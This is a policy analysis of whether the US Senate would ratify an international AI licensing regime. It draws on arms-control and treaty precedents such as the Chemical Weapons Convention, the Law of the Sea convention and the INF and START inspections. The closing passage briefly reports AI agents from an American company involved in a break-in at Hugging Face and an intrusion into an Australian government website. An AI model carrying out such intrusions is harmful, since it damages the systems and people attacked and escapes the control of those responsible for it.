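The Law of the Sea convention contains the closest precedent for an international AI licence. It created the International Seabed Authority, and companies need the Authority's permission to mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, largely because of its mining rules. A 1994 agreement changed those rules and guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved the convention twice, by 19 votes to none in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007. The navy and the oil industry supported it.

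In 2012, 34 Republican senators announced that they would vote against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, enough to defeat it, and its supporters gave up on a vote. The opponents disliked paying royalties to the International Seabed Authority and letting it decide who could mine. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law instead. An international AI agency would probably face more opposition, because it would license work done inside the United States by some of the country's most valuable companies, while the Authority licenses activity on a seabed that no country owns.

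### What the Senate attached to the chemical weapons treaty

In 1997, the U.S. Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention subject to 28 conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, the text of the conditions is almost as long as the treaty. Some were specific to chemical weapons, such as when American troops could use tear gas, but others would be easy to copy into an AI treaty.

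| Subject | Condition in 1997 | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | No sample taken in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory | Reviewers could examine American code and weights only in the United States |
| Business secrets | If an agency employee's leak causes financial harm, the United States must withhold half its yearly contribution until the agency waives that person's immunity or the matter is resolved | A leaked licence application could cost the agency much of its budget |
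| Intelligence | The agency gets none until officials certify that it can protect sources | The agency might not hear about a suspected secret data centre |
| Money | The regular contribution may not exceed $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation | The agency might be unable to hire enough reviewers |
| Amendments | Each one returns to the Senate as a treaty | If the treaty text fixed a computing threshold, 34 senators could block a new one |
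| Searches | Inspectors need a warrant if a site's owner refuses them entry | A developer could make inspectors wait for a judge |

The spending limit could hurt American companies if they needed prior approval to develop AI, because an understaffed agency would leave their applications unanswered. When a chemical weapons agency has too few staff, it only carries out fewer inspections.

Two conditions on compliance suggest how senators might respond to fears that China would cheat. The resolution recorded the Senate's concern that American intelligence agencies had little confidence they could monitor the convention. The Senate still approved it, but required briefings at least four times a year. If the president found a violation that threatened American security, he had to seek a challenge inspection and sanctions. If the violation lasted more than a year, he had to ask the Senate whether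 the United States should stay in the convention. Senators were willing to accept imperfect verification, at least for weapons that the American armed forces no longer wanted.

The Senate dropped five other conditions that would have kept Clinton from ratifying. One would have made the United States wait until Russia had ratified. Senators could likewise insist that China ratify an AI treaty first, and if China demanded the same of the United States, neither country would join.

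In *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out the conditions but reserved his constitutional powers. He noted that such conditions cannot change how the Constitution divides authority between the president and the Senate.

### The president's right to refuse

Congress added more protections in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. International inspectors may not enter any American site without authorisation from the State Department, and an FBI agent goes with them. The president may object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection. The owner of a plant may refuse entry for "any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A company that loses trade secrets to an inspector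 can sue the American government, which must then try to recover the money and impose sanctions on whoever was responsible.

The act also bars inspectors from research data unless the convention requires access. Chemical inspectors often don't need this data because they look for particular substances. AI reviewers could not judge a planned training run without the developer's research, so an AI treaty would have to require access to it explicitly.

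A company that wanted a licence would usually let inspectors in, since it could lose the licence by refusing. But the 1998 act also forbids the government to make people give up constitutional rights in exchange for a public contract or benefit. If Congress copied that rule and courts counted a training licence as a benefit, regulators could not require developers to consent in advance to searches.

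Section 307 goes furthest, as it lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the United States, according to the U.S. Code. The convention does not let a government refuse a challenge inspection. A president who used section 307 to refuse one could therefore break the treaty while obeying American law, since American courts follow a later statute over an earlier treaty. There were no challenge inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so presidents had no occasion to use section 307 against one.

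Senators could put this exception into an AI treaty in two ways. A narrow version would let the president keep inspectors out of a data centre. The agency could still refuse a licence, but it could not confirm that the company had obeyed. A broader version would let the president approve a training run after the agency had refused it. China would surely demand the same right. Each government would then have the final say over its own developers, and the agency's refusals would be only advisory, though a government would have to overrule them publicly.

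The exception would also come up more often for AI. Few chemical plants hold military secrets, so a president would rarely have a plausible security reason to turn inspectors away from one. But AI is in use throughout the armed forces, so he could give such a reason for protecting almost any frontier developer.

Even so, the exception might be worth accepting if the Senate would not approve a treaty without it. A president who disagreed with one decision could override it and stay in the treaty, whereas without the exception he might withdraw. The other members would at least know that he had refused, and could decide whether to resume training themselves. This would help against secret cheating, but not against a government willing to race openly.

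### The sovereigntist case

In 2000, the legal scholar Peter Spiro used the name "new sovereigntists" for Americans who saw binding international law as a threat to self-government. Jeremy Rabkin, another legal scholar, has defended this view by arguing that a constitution can protect citizens only if no outside authority can overrule the government it creates.

This worry applies to an international veto over AI. An American who dislikes a federal regulator's decision can vote for a different president, complain to a member of Congress or sue. None of these would work against a board of 15 governments, some of which do not hold free elections. The Senate would consent only once, but the board would go on making decisions for decades, about models that senators could not have foreseen when they voted.

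Sovereigntists also argue that treaties bind the United States more tightly than they bind its rivals. In *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, blamed the country's legalistic and litigious culture and pointed out that the United States complied for years with SALT II, a 1979 missile agreement that the Senate never approved. An American AI company would have lawyers, whistleblowers and competitors ready to report a violation, while a Chinese company might have fewer. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Heritage also objected that the treaty treated all countries alike, although the United States had special responsibilities for global security.

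The constitutional argument draws on *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 federal appeals court decision. The members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had agreed at their meetings how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, each country could still use. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, claimed that American regulators had allowed more than those decisions permitted and asked the court to enforce them. The court refused. It reasoned that if such decisions counted as law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or treaty members could change American obligations without the Senate. The judges treated the decisions as political commitments that courts do not enforce, which let them avoid deciding whether the Constitution forbids such arrangements.

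On this reasoning, an AI agency's refusal would not by itself stop an American company. Congress would need to pass a law giving the refusal legal force. A law that automatically made every future refusal binding would raise the question the court avoided. Congress could instead tell an American regulator to consider the agency's decision before making its own. That would be much safer constitutionally, but the regulator could disagree with the agency.

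Defenders of international institutions answer that a country uses its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise, much as a person uses freedom to sign a contract. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in 1995 that modern states exercise sovereignty largely by taking part in international regimes. Americans would also gain something from a veto, since they now have no say over a Chinese training run that might endanger them.

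The constitutional objection is also less settled than sovereigntists sometimes suggest. Under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), panels that included foreign members could overrule American officials on import duties, and their decisions replaced review by American courts. Opponents challenged this, but no court struck it down. A 1945 law lets the president impose sanctions that the UN Security Council has ordered, although the United States can veto any such order.

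These replies work better for a fixed cap than for a veto, because senators can read a cap before they vote on it and voters can hold them responsible for it. With a veto, senators would be voting without knowing what a licensing board will decide in ten years. The right to withdraw reduces this problem, but only if withdrawal remains realistic.

### Avoiding the two-thirds vote

Presidents make most international agreements without the treaty procedure. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* explains that executive agreements do not go to the Senate for advice and consent. Some rest on the president's own authority, while others, called congressional-executive agreements, rest on a law that both houses pass.

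| Route | Approval in Congress | Main weakness for an AI veto |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | 34 senators can stop it |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, though a Senate minority of 41 can usually block the bill | Senators may insist on a treaty |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | None | The next president can drop it, and it may lack force against companies |

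An international agreement can fail as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, with enough votes to pass as an ordinary law. In 1993 the Senate passed the law that put NAFTA into effect by 61 votes to 38, but the same vote in 2012 was not enough to approve the disabilities convention because it was submitted as a treaty.

Arms control has also used the second route. Congress approved the 1972 limits on American and Soviet missile launchers by joint resolution, and a 1961 law allows military limits to rest on either a treaty or legislation. But in one of its 1997 conditions, the Senate declared that it would consider militarily significant limits only as treaties. The Arms Control Association says the Senate had attached similar language to other major agreements to discourage presidents from bypassing the two-thirds rule. The declaration does not repeal the 1961 law, but a president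 who ignored the declaration would anger senators whose votes he needed. He could argue that a limit on commercial training runs is not a limit on armaments, though the Pentagon's reliance on commercial models would weaken that argument.

An agreement made on the president's own authority, without Senate ratification, would be quickest. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. President Trump took the United States out, President Biden rejoined, and Trump left again. China might agree to exchange information on those terms, but would be unwise to halt its own developers based on a promise that might last only four years.

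The president would also need legal power over American developers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law to restrict Anthropic's models in June, but that law covers transfers of technology to foreigners. It gives him no obvious power to stop an American company from training a model in the United States with American staff. Even a president who avoided the treaty procedure would therefore probably need Congress to pass a new law to enforce a veto over training.

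### AI in Congress

No federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. Before Trump signed his June executive order on testing, some officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, linked the delay to reported calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

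The final order's disclaimer, as published in the Federal Register, does not prohibit licensing under another law, although Tech Policy Press wrote that the order explicitly forbids the FDA approach. No executive order could prevent Congress from creating a licensing system. The order is good evidence of what Trump wanted in June, but not of a lasting legal barrier.

Several members of Congress want stricter rules. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to release an advanced model. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to Scripps News's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*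 (2026).

Two milder House bills have sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. As Scripps News describes them, all three bills would leave the power to intervene with American companies and officials, not an international body.

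Republicans disagree among themselves even about modest rules. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would require companies to build an emergency switch into advanced models. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that the bill might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Any one senator can deny unanimous consent, so the episode is weak evidence of how the full Senate would have voted.

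Some Democrats want an agreement with China. Before Xi's visit in September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate common rules for testing advanced systems and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). Sanders went further and asked for a comprehensive treaty with a pause and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*). Even if all 17 voted for such a treaty, it would need 50 more votes.

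The United States has signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty, but the Senate has not voted on it. The European Union has ratified it, according to El Español's *La UE cambia las normas* (2026). The convention lets each member choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The lack of a Senate vote is weak evidence of how senators would treat an international veto over AI, since neither Biden nor Trump made ratification a priority. A president who did could use the convention to test, with little at stake, whether the Senate would accept any binding AI treaty.

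The public looks more favourable than Congress. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed Americans arguments for and against an international agency to regulate large AI projects. About three-quarters supported the idea, including majorities of both parties. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if they slowed development. Neither survey included a question about giving China a vote on an American company's plans. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, although polls that year found that about four in five Americans supported it.

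### Party and institution

Four of the treaties in the table reached the Senate floor. Democratic presidents had submitted all four, no Democrat voted against any of them, and nearly all the opposition came from Republicans. When Republican presidents sought consent for nuclear agreements with inspections, the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 in 1988 and START by 93 to 6 in 1992. Many Republican senators therefore seem to object more to Democratic presidents' arms control treaties than to arms control itself, though the end of the Cold War also made the INF Treaty and START easier to support.

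But both parties have defended the Senate's powers. The 1997 conditions repeated a rule that Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator, had first attached to the INF Treaty, which bars a president from reinterpreting a treaty without the Senate's agreement. The Kyoto vote was unanimous. In *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2011), Baker Spring urged senators to honour the 1999 decision, partly because its critics were attacking the Senate's integrity as an institution.

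A Republican president would probably have the best chance of getting an AI treaty approved. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats in the Senate elected in 2024, so if they all supported a treaty that Trump had negotiated with Xi, it would need 20 Republican votes. Judging by the votes of 1999 and 2012, a Democratic president might struggle to get half as many for the same treaty.

But a Republican president's support may not be enough for a treaty that creates a licensing body. George W. Bush asked the Senate to approve the Law of the Sea convention in 2007. The Foreign Relations Committee and the navy supported it, but Senate leaders never brought it to the floor.

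## When great powers accepted intrusive verification

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US Senate approved it in 1988. Each government could inspect the other's bases, depots and former missile factories, and Soviet inspectors could live beside a rocket plant in Utah. Inspections continued under later treaties on long-range weapons, with a short break, until 2020. Great powers have opened some very secret places to a rival, but only after limiting what the inspectors could see.

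### Why the United States withdrew its own demand

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a nuclear missile that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy comparable American missiles there and to seek limits on both. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but Coe and Vaynman point out that these smaller missiles travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. The United States therefore demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost free access to any site connected with missiles.

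Coe and Vaynman date this demand to the first round of talks, in the early 1980s. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, dates it to March 1987. That month the United States also proposed that each side station inspectors permanently on the other's territory, according to *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. Moscow had long refused such access, but in 1987 it surprised the Americans by agreeing. That April, Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more thorough system than the United States was prepared to accept.

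American officials now faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories. They worried that inspectors would learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and the CIA recommended doing without inspections. On 25 August, American negotiators proposed far fewer inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said the Soviets must not use verification to acquire technology unrelated to the treaty.

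The State Department denied that it had softened its position. It said that a total ban, which Gorbachev had accepted in July, was easier to check than the earlier plan to let each side keep 100 warheads. This is true, since under a ban a single missile proves a violation, but it does not fully explain the change. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the other reason a week after the signing, in a speech reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said that only inspections at any time and place could offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles, and that it was not in America's interest to give Soviet inspectors that right.

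The final treaty allowed short-notice visits only to sites that the two governments had listed. Nitze argued that this was enough because the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing, so the missiles would have little military value.

In February 1988, however, a newspaper report in the same CIA file cited unnamed sources who said the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the Soviets had more SS-20s than the 650 they had declared. The Senate approved the treaty three months later without settling the question.

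### The Soviet change of mind

Before the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would find weaknesses in their weapons. They also believed that openness would make their own citizens doubt the authority of the Soviet system, according to Egel and Vaynman. Memoirs and records of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, show that Gorbachev and his colleagues came to believe the armed forces used secrecy largely to hide waste and incompetence. They concluded that inspectors might embarrass the generals but would do little to change the balance of power.

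The generals also lost influence. In May 1987 a West German teenager flew a small plane across the Soviet border and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the humiliation to replace his defence minister.

Soviet officers had grounds to complain that the INF Treaty required their country to destroy 239 new SS-23 missiles, because Moscow put the missile's range at 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit. But the armed forces supported the treaty as a whole, because it removed American missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets within minutes.

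### At the factory gates

The August plan had dropped the resident inspectors, but the final treaty restored them because of a factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. American negotiators needed a way to tell which missile was inside a closed canister leaving the plant. They proposed a sensor that would distinguish the two without revealing the SS-25's technical details.

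The sensor, an X-ray scanner, was not ready until early 1990, almost two years after the treaty took effect. That March, the Soviets ignored American protests and moved several missiles out of the plant before the two governments had agreed on how to use the scanner, but the treaty remained in force. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that governments can sign an agreement before all the monitoring equipment works, if they have cruder methods to begin with.

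Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for American Pershing II missiles. They examined every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for as long as 13 years. The Soviet plant was in Votkinsk, which had previously been closed to foreigners.

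According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official American history (Harahan, 2019), American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia within 60 days of July 1988. Soviet teams could visit 31 sites in the United States and five allied countries. The treaty gave the two sides the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year. By comparison, a 1986 agreement on watching military exercises in Europe had produced only five inspections in its first year.

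To protect secrets, escorts accompanied every inspection team. The new American inspection agency had three deputy directors, and the director of the FBI chose the one responsible for counterintelligence. Early estimates were that the agency would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

By mid-1991, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia of starting to test a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s, and left the treaty in August 2019. Even if inspections had continued, they might not have caught such tests, since inspectors could visit only listed sites.

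### START I and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, counted as carrying no more than 6,000 warheads. Nitze had expected it to need more inspection than the INF Treaty because it set a cap instead of a ban, so finding a missile would not show a violation unless inspectors also knew the total. Vaynman reports in *Enemies in Agreement* that in February 1988 Shultz told colleagues they would have to weigh how intrusive the new inspections would be against their effect on American security. The INF experience helped reassure both sides. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Colonel Shabalin, a Soviet inspection officer, said it had proved the inspections' "high effectiveness" and could be used for strategic weapons.

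START I allowed up to 15 inspections a year to check declared numbers and up to 10 to count the warheads on particular missiles. Inspectors kept watch at the gates of the Votkinsk missile factory, and the two sides exchanged recordings of the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. A government that suspected an unlisted site could request a visit through the treaty's joint commission, but the other government could refuse.

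New START, which took effect in 2011, reduced each side's limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. It ended the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base, and their hosts would open its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could first cover the warheads to hide their design.

Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He said NATO specialists had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases with drones, and asked why NATO countries should now inspect such places. Putin also wanted to put pressure on Washington over its support for Ukraine, so his stated reason may not have been the main one. But inspections that had seemed safe for a decade were plausibly more dangerous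 once Russia was fighting a country that received American intelligence. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

### Two routes to agreement

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or mass protests, makes other governments less sure of what it will do. Most scholars associate this kind of uncertainty with conflict, but she thinks it can also make arms control between rivals more likely, in two ways.

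She calls one route hedging. Two states that expect each other to show restraint may not bother with a written agreement. If one of them becomes less predictable, they may write down the rules and exchange some information, but without inspectors. She calls the other route risking. A state that is sure its rival would cheat will refuse any deal. If a change in the rival's politics makes it less sure, it may take a chance on cooperation, but only with intrusive inspections to protect itself.

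An example with invented numbers shows how monitoring can change a state's decision to join an agreement. The state gains 5 if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 without monitoring, 5 with regular reports and 2 with intrusive inspections, because closer monitoring lets it discover the cheating sooner. The state also loses 0.4 from the reports or 1 from the inspections, mainly because they expose its secrets. If it refuses any arrangement, its payoff is 0.

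| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal restraint | Agreement with reports | Agreement with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 | 4.10 | 3.65 | Informal restraint |
| 15% | 2.75 | 3.10 | 2.95 | Reports (hedging) |
| 55% | −3.25 | −0.90 | 0.15 | Inspections (risking) |
| 90% | −8.50 | −4.40 | −2.30 | No deal |

In the third row, the state still thinks its rival will probably cheat, but it signs anyway. Vaynman argues that a government only has to become less certain that its rival will cheat. It does not need to trust the rival or know that a reformer has taken over there.

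The INF talks are her main example of risking. On 10 September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers met in Miami to discuss how much verification to demand. They still disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials were also watching American politics. Reagan's party had lost the 1986 midterm elections, and the Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened him. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued that Moscow needed a major new initiative to get any agreement before Reagan left office. The next day the Politburo agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from long-range missiles and missile defence.

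Yakovlev's memorandum supports Vaynman's view that domestic politics mattered, but it only partly fits her theory. He was thinking about a deadline and how to persuade a weakened president, which is not the same as being unsure whether that president would cheat. Gorbachev's policies had also changed, so it is hard to tell whether American officials signed because they had become uncertain about the Soviet Union or because it was offering better terms.

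### What the data show

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year and only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, so it is a poor measure of how often equal rivals agree to inspect each other.

Vaynman's statistical work compares pairs of states, including pairs that reached no agreement. She estimates whether changes of leadership or public unrest make an agreement more likely, and how much monitoring the agreement then contains. Her 2014 dissertation, also called *Enemies in Agreement*, used data for 1816 to 2007. It found that both made agreements more likely after allowing for other causes, and that their effect on monitoring depended on the two states' earlier relations.

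The book adds detailed case studies. India and Pakistan signed the Lahore Declaration in 1999, after changes of government in both countries, and promised to notify each other of missile tests. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which included extensive inspections, followed the election of a new Iranian president. These varied cases make it less likely that the theory describes only the end of the Cold War.

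Still, leaders change far more often than rivals sign treaties. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, and the first two deaths led to no agreement on medium-range missiles. Upheaval may make arms control more likely but still improbable.

### Cost, parity and satellites

The Soviet economy was in trouble and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms, which helps explain why he sought so many agreements at once. It explains the INF Treaty itself less well, because both sides had already paid for most of the missiles, and the inspections cost money too. The economic burden also predated 1987.

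Rough equality helps explain the treaties, but it did not require equal sacrifice. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Afterward, neither side had any of the banned missiles, and both still had enough long-range weapons to destroy the other. A country that is behind in AI has no assurance that an agreement would leave it as evenly matched with its rivals.

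Better satellites made the missile limits of 1972 possible, but they could not reliably find mobile missiles. They still helped verify the INF Treaty, which required the Soviet Union, when the United States asked, to open the roofs of its SS-25 shelters and move the missiles and launchers completely outside for satellites to photograph. Satellites reduced the need for inspectors but did not eliminate it.

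Many Americans credit the 1987 INF Treaty to the missiles that NATO deployed in Europe from 1983. The missiles gave Moscow something to gain from a ban on such weapons, so there might have been no treaty without them. But the Soviet Union first responded by walking out of the talks, and it took another four years and a new Soviet leader to reach agreement. Amodei's plan to widen the American lead in AI before negotiating relies on similar reasoning, and might at first produce a similar walkout.

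### What the inspectors never controlled

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each side could keep | No missiles of the banned ranges | 6,000 counted warheads | 1,550 deployed warheads |
| Main inspections | 20 short-notice visits a year at first, falling to 10, plus factory monitors | Up to 25 a year, plus factory monitors | Up to 18 a year |
| Who judged compliance | The two governments | The parties | The two governments |
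| Who could forbid a new programme in advance | Nobody beyond the treaty's fixed bans | Nobody beyond the treaty's fixed bans | Nobody |

All three treaties dealt with objects that inspectors could count. Each side kept other powerful weapons. Nitze said that after the INF Treaty, NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, some able to reach deep into the Soviet Union. The parties inspected each other directly, and disputes went to joint commissions that could act only by agreement.

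None of the treaties put research on a leading technology under inspection. The INF Treaty banned flight tests of the missiles it prohibited, and START I banned tests of some new missiles, including new types of very heavy missile. But the technology that most worried Moscow in the 1980s was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against missiles, partly in space. At the Reykjavík summit in October 1986, Gorbachev tried to confine SDI to the laboratory, and the summit failed when Reagan refused.

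The INF Treaty became possible after the Politburo stopped making it depend on SDI. At the Washington summit, the two leaders agreed that each country could do any research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, but they did not agree on what it permitted. Nitze said the wording would help protect SDI. The ABM Treaty restricted the development of some missile defences, but it had no inspectors. The superpowers accepted some limits on development and some intrusive inspections, but never both for the technology they thought would matter most. A cap on frontier training runs would require both. An international veto would go further, because another body would decide about programmes that the parties had not yet planned.

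### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Inspectors could count advanced chips, which only a few factories make. But Nitze could tolerate a few hidden missiles because an army had to test them and train with them in the open. A developer could secretly train and test a model in one building, then copy it to other computers. A small violation could therefore matter much more, and governments might demand more certainty than they did in 1987.

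The equipment is further behind, since nobody has a counterpart to the Votkinsk scanner for a whole data centre. Governments could begin with registers and cameras, as the American inspectors at Votkinsk began without their scanner, but those inspectors were watching one factory that made a few large objects.

American and Chinese leaders might also reconsider how much secrecy they need, as Gorbachev did, and Anthropic has already offered access to outside evaluators. But Gorbachev overruled his own generals, whereas an American president would have to overrule private companies as well as the Pentagon. For inspections of any data centres the companies had abroad, the president would also need the host governments' consent, as Reagan did for inspections in Europe.

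The United States and China have less experience of negotiating with each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had. Washington and Moscow had discussed nuclear limits for almost two decades before the INF Treaty. CSIS's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), an announcement of a talk about Vaynman's book, notes that several American administrations have tried to start arms control talks with China. The two countries have never signed a treaty to inspect each other's weapons. But China accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it does not reject inspection on principle.

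A clean record may be less important. The United States signed the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was violating the ABM Treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, a breach Moscow admitted only in 1989. So chip smuggling or cyberattacks by China would not necessarily rule out an agreement.

Vaynman's theory has unclear implications for late 2026. Xi has led China since 2012, so American officials' views of him are probably fairly settled. Within a few months, Trump moved from rejecting any global scheme to control AI to announcing "joint guardrails" with Xi. This may have made Beijing less sure what he wants, but he is the same president, and the theory is about changes in a country's politics. A change at the Communist Party's next congress, due in 2027, or the American presidential election of 2028 would test the theory more clearly. If officials on both sides now expect the other to cheat,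 then under the theory any new agreement would need intrusive inspections, the hardest kind to provide for AI.

This year's AI incidents could create a different kind of opening for verification. The nearest precedent is the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. That July, Gorbachev criticized nuclear officials for telling the leadership for 30 years that everything was safe, and in September his government accepted inspections of military exercises. His interest in inspections predated the accident, since he had already offered them in January, but the accident seems to have strengthened his distrust of secretive institutions.

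The break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusion into an Australian government website have had a smaller effect so far. They gave Washington and Beijing a reason to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither government has offered to let the other inspect its developers. Both incidents involved agents from an American company, which the United States can regulate on its own. American officials would have more reason to want access to Chinese laboratories if a Chinese system caused serious damage in the United States. But if they suspected Beijing had ordered the attack, China might refuse to admit their inspectors for the reason Putin gave in 2023.
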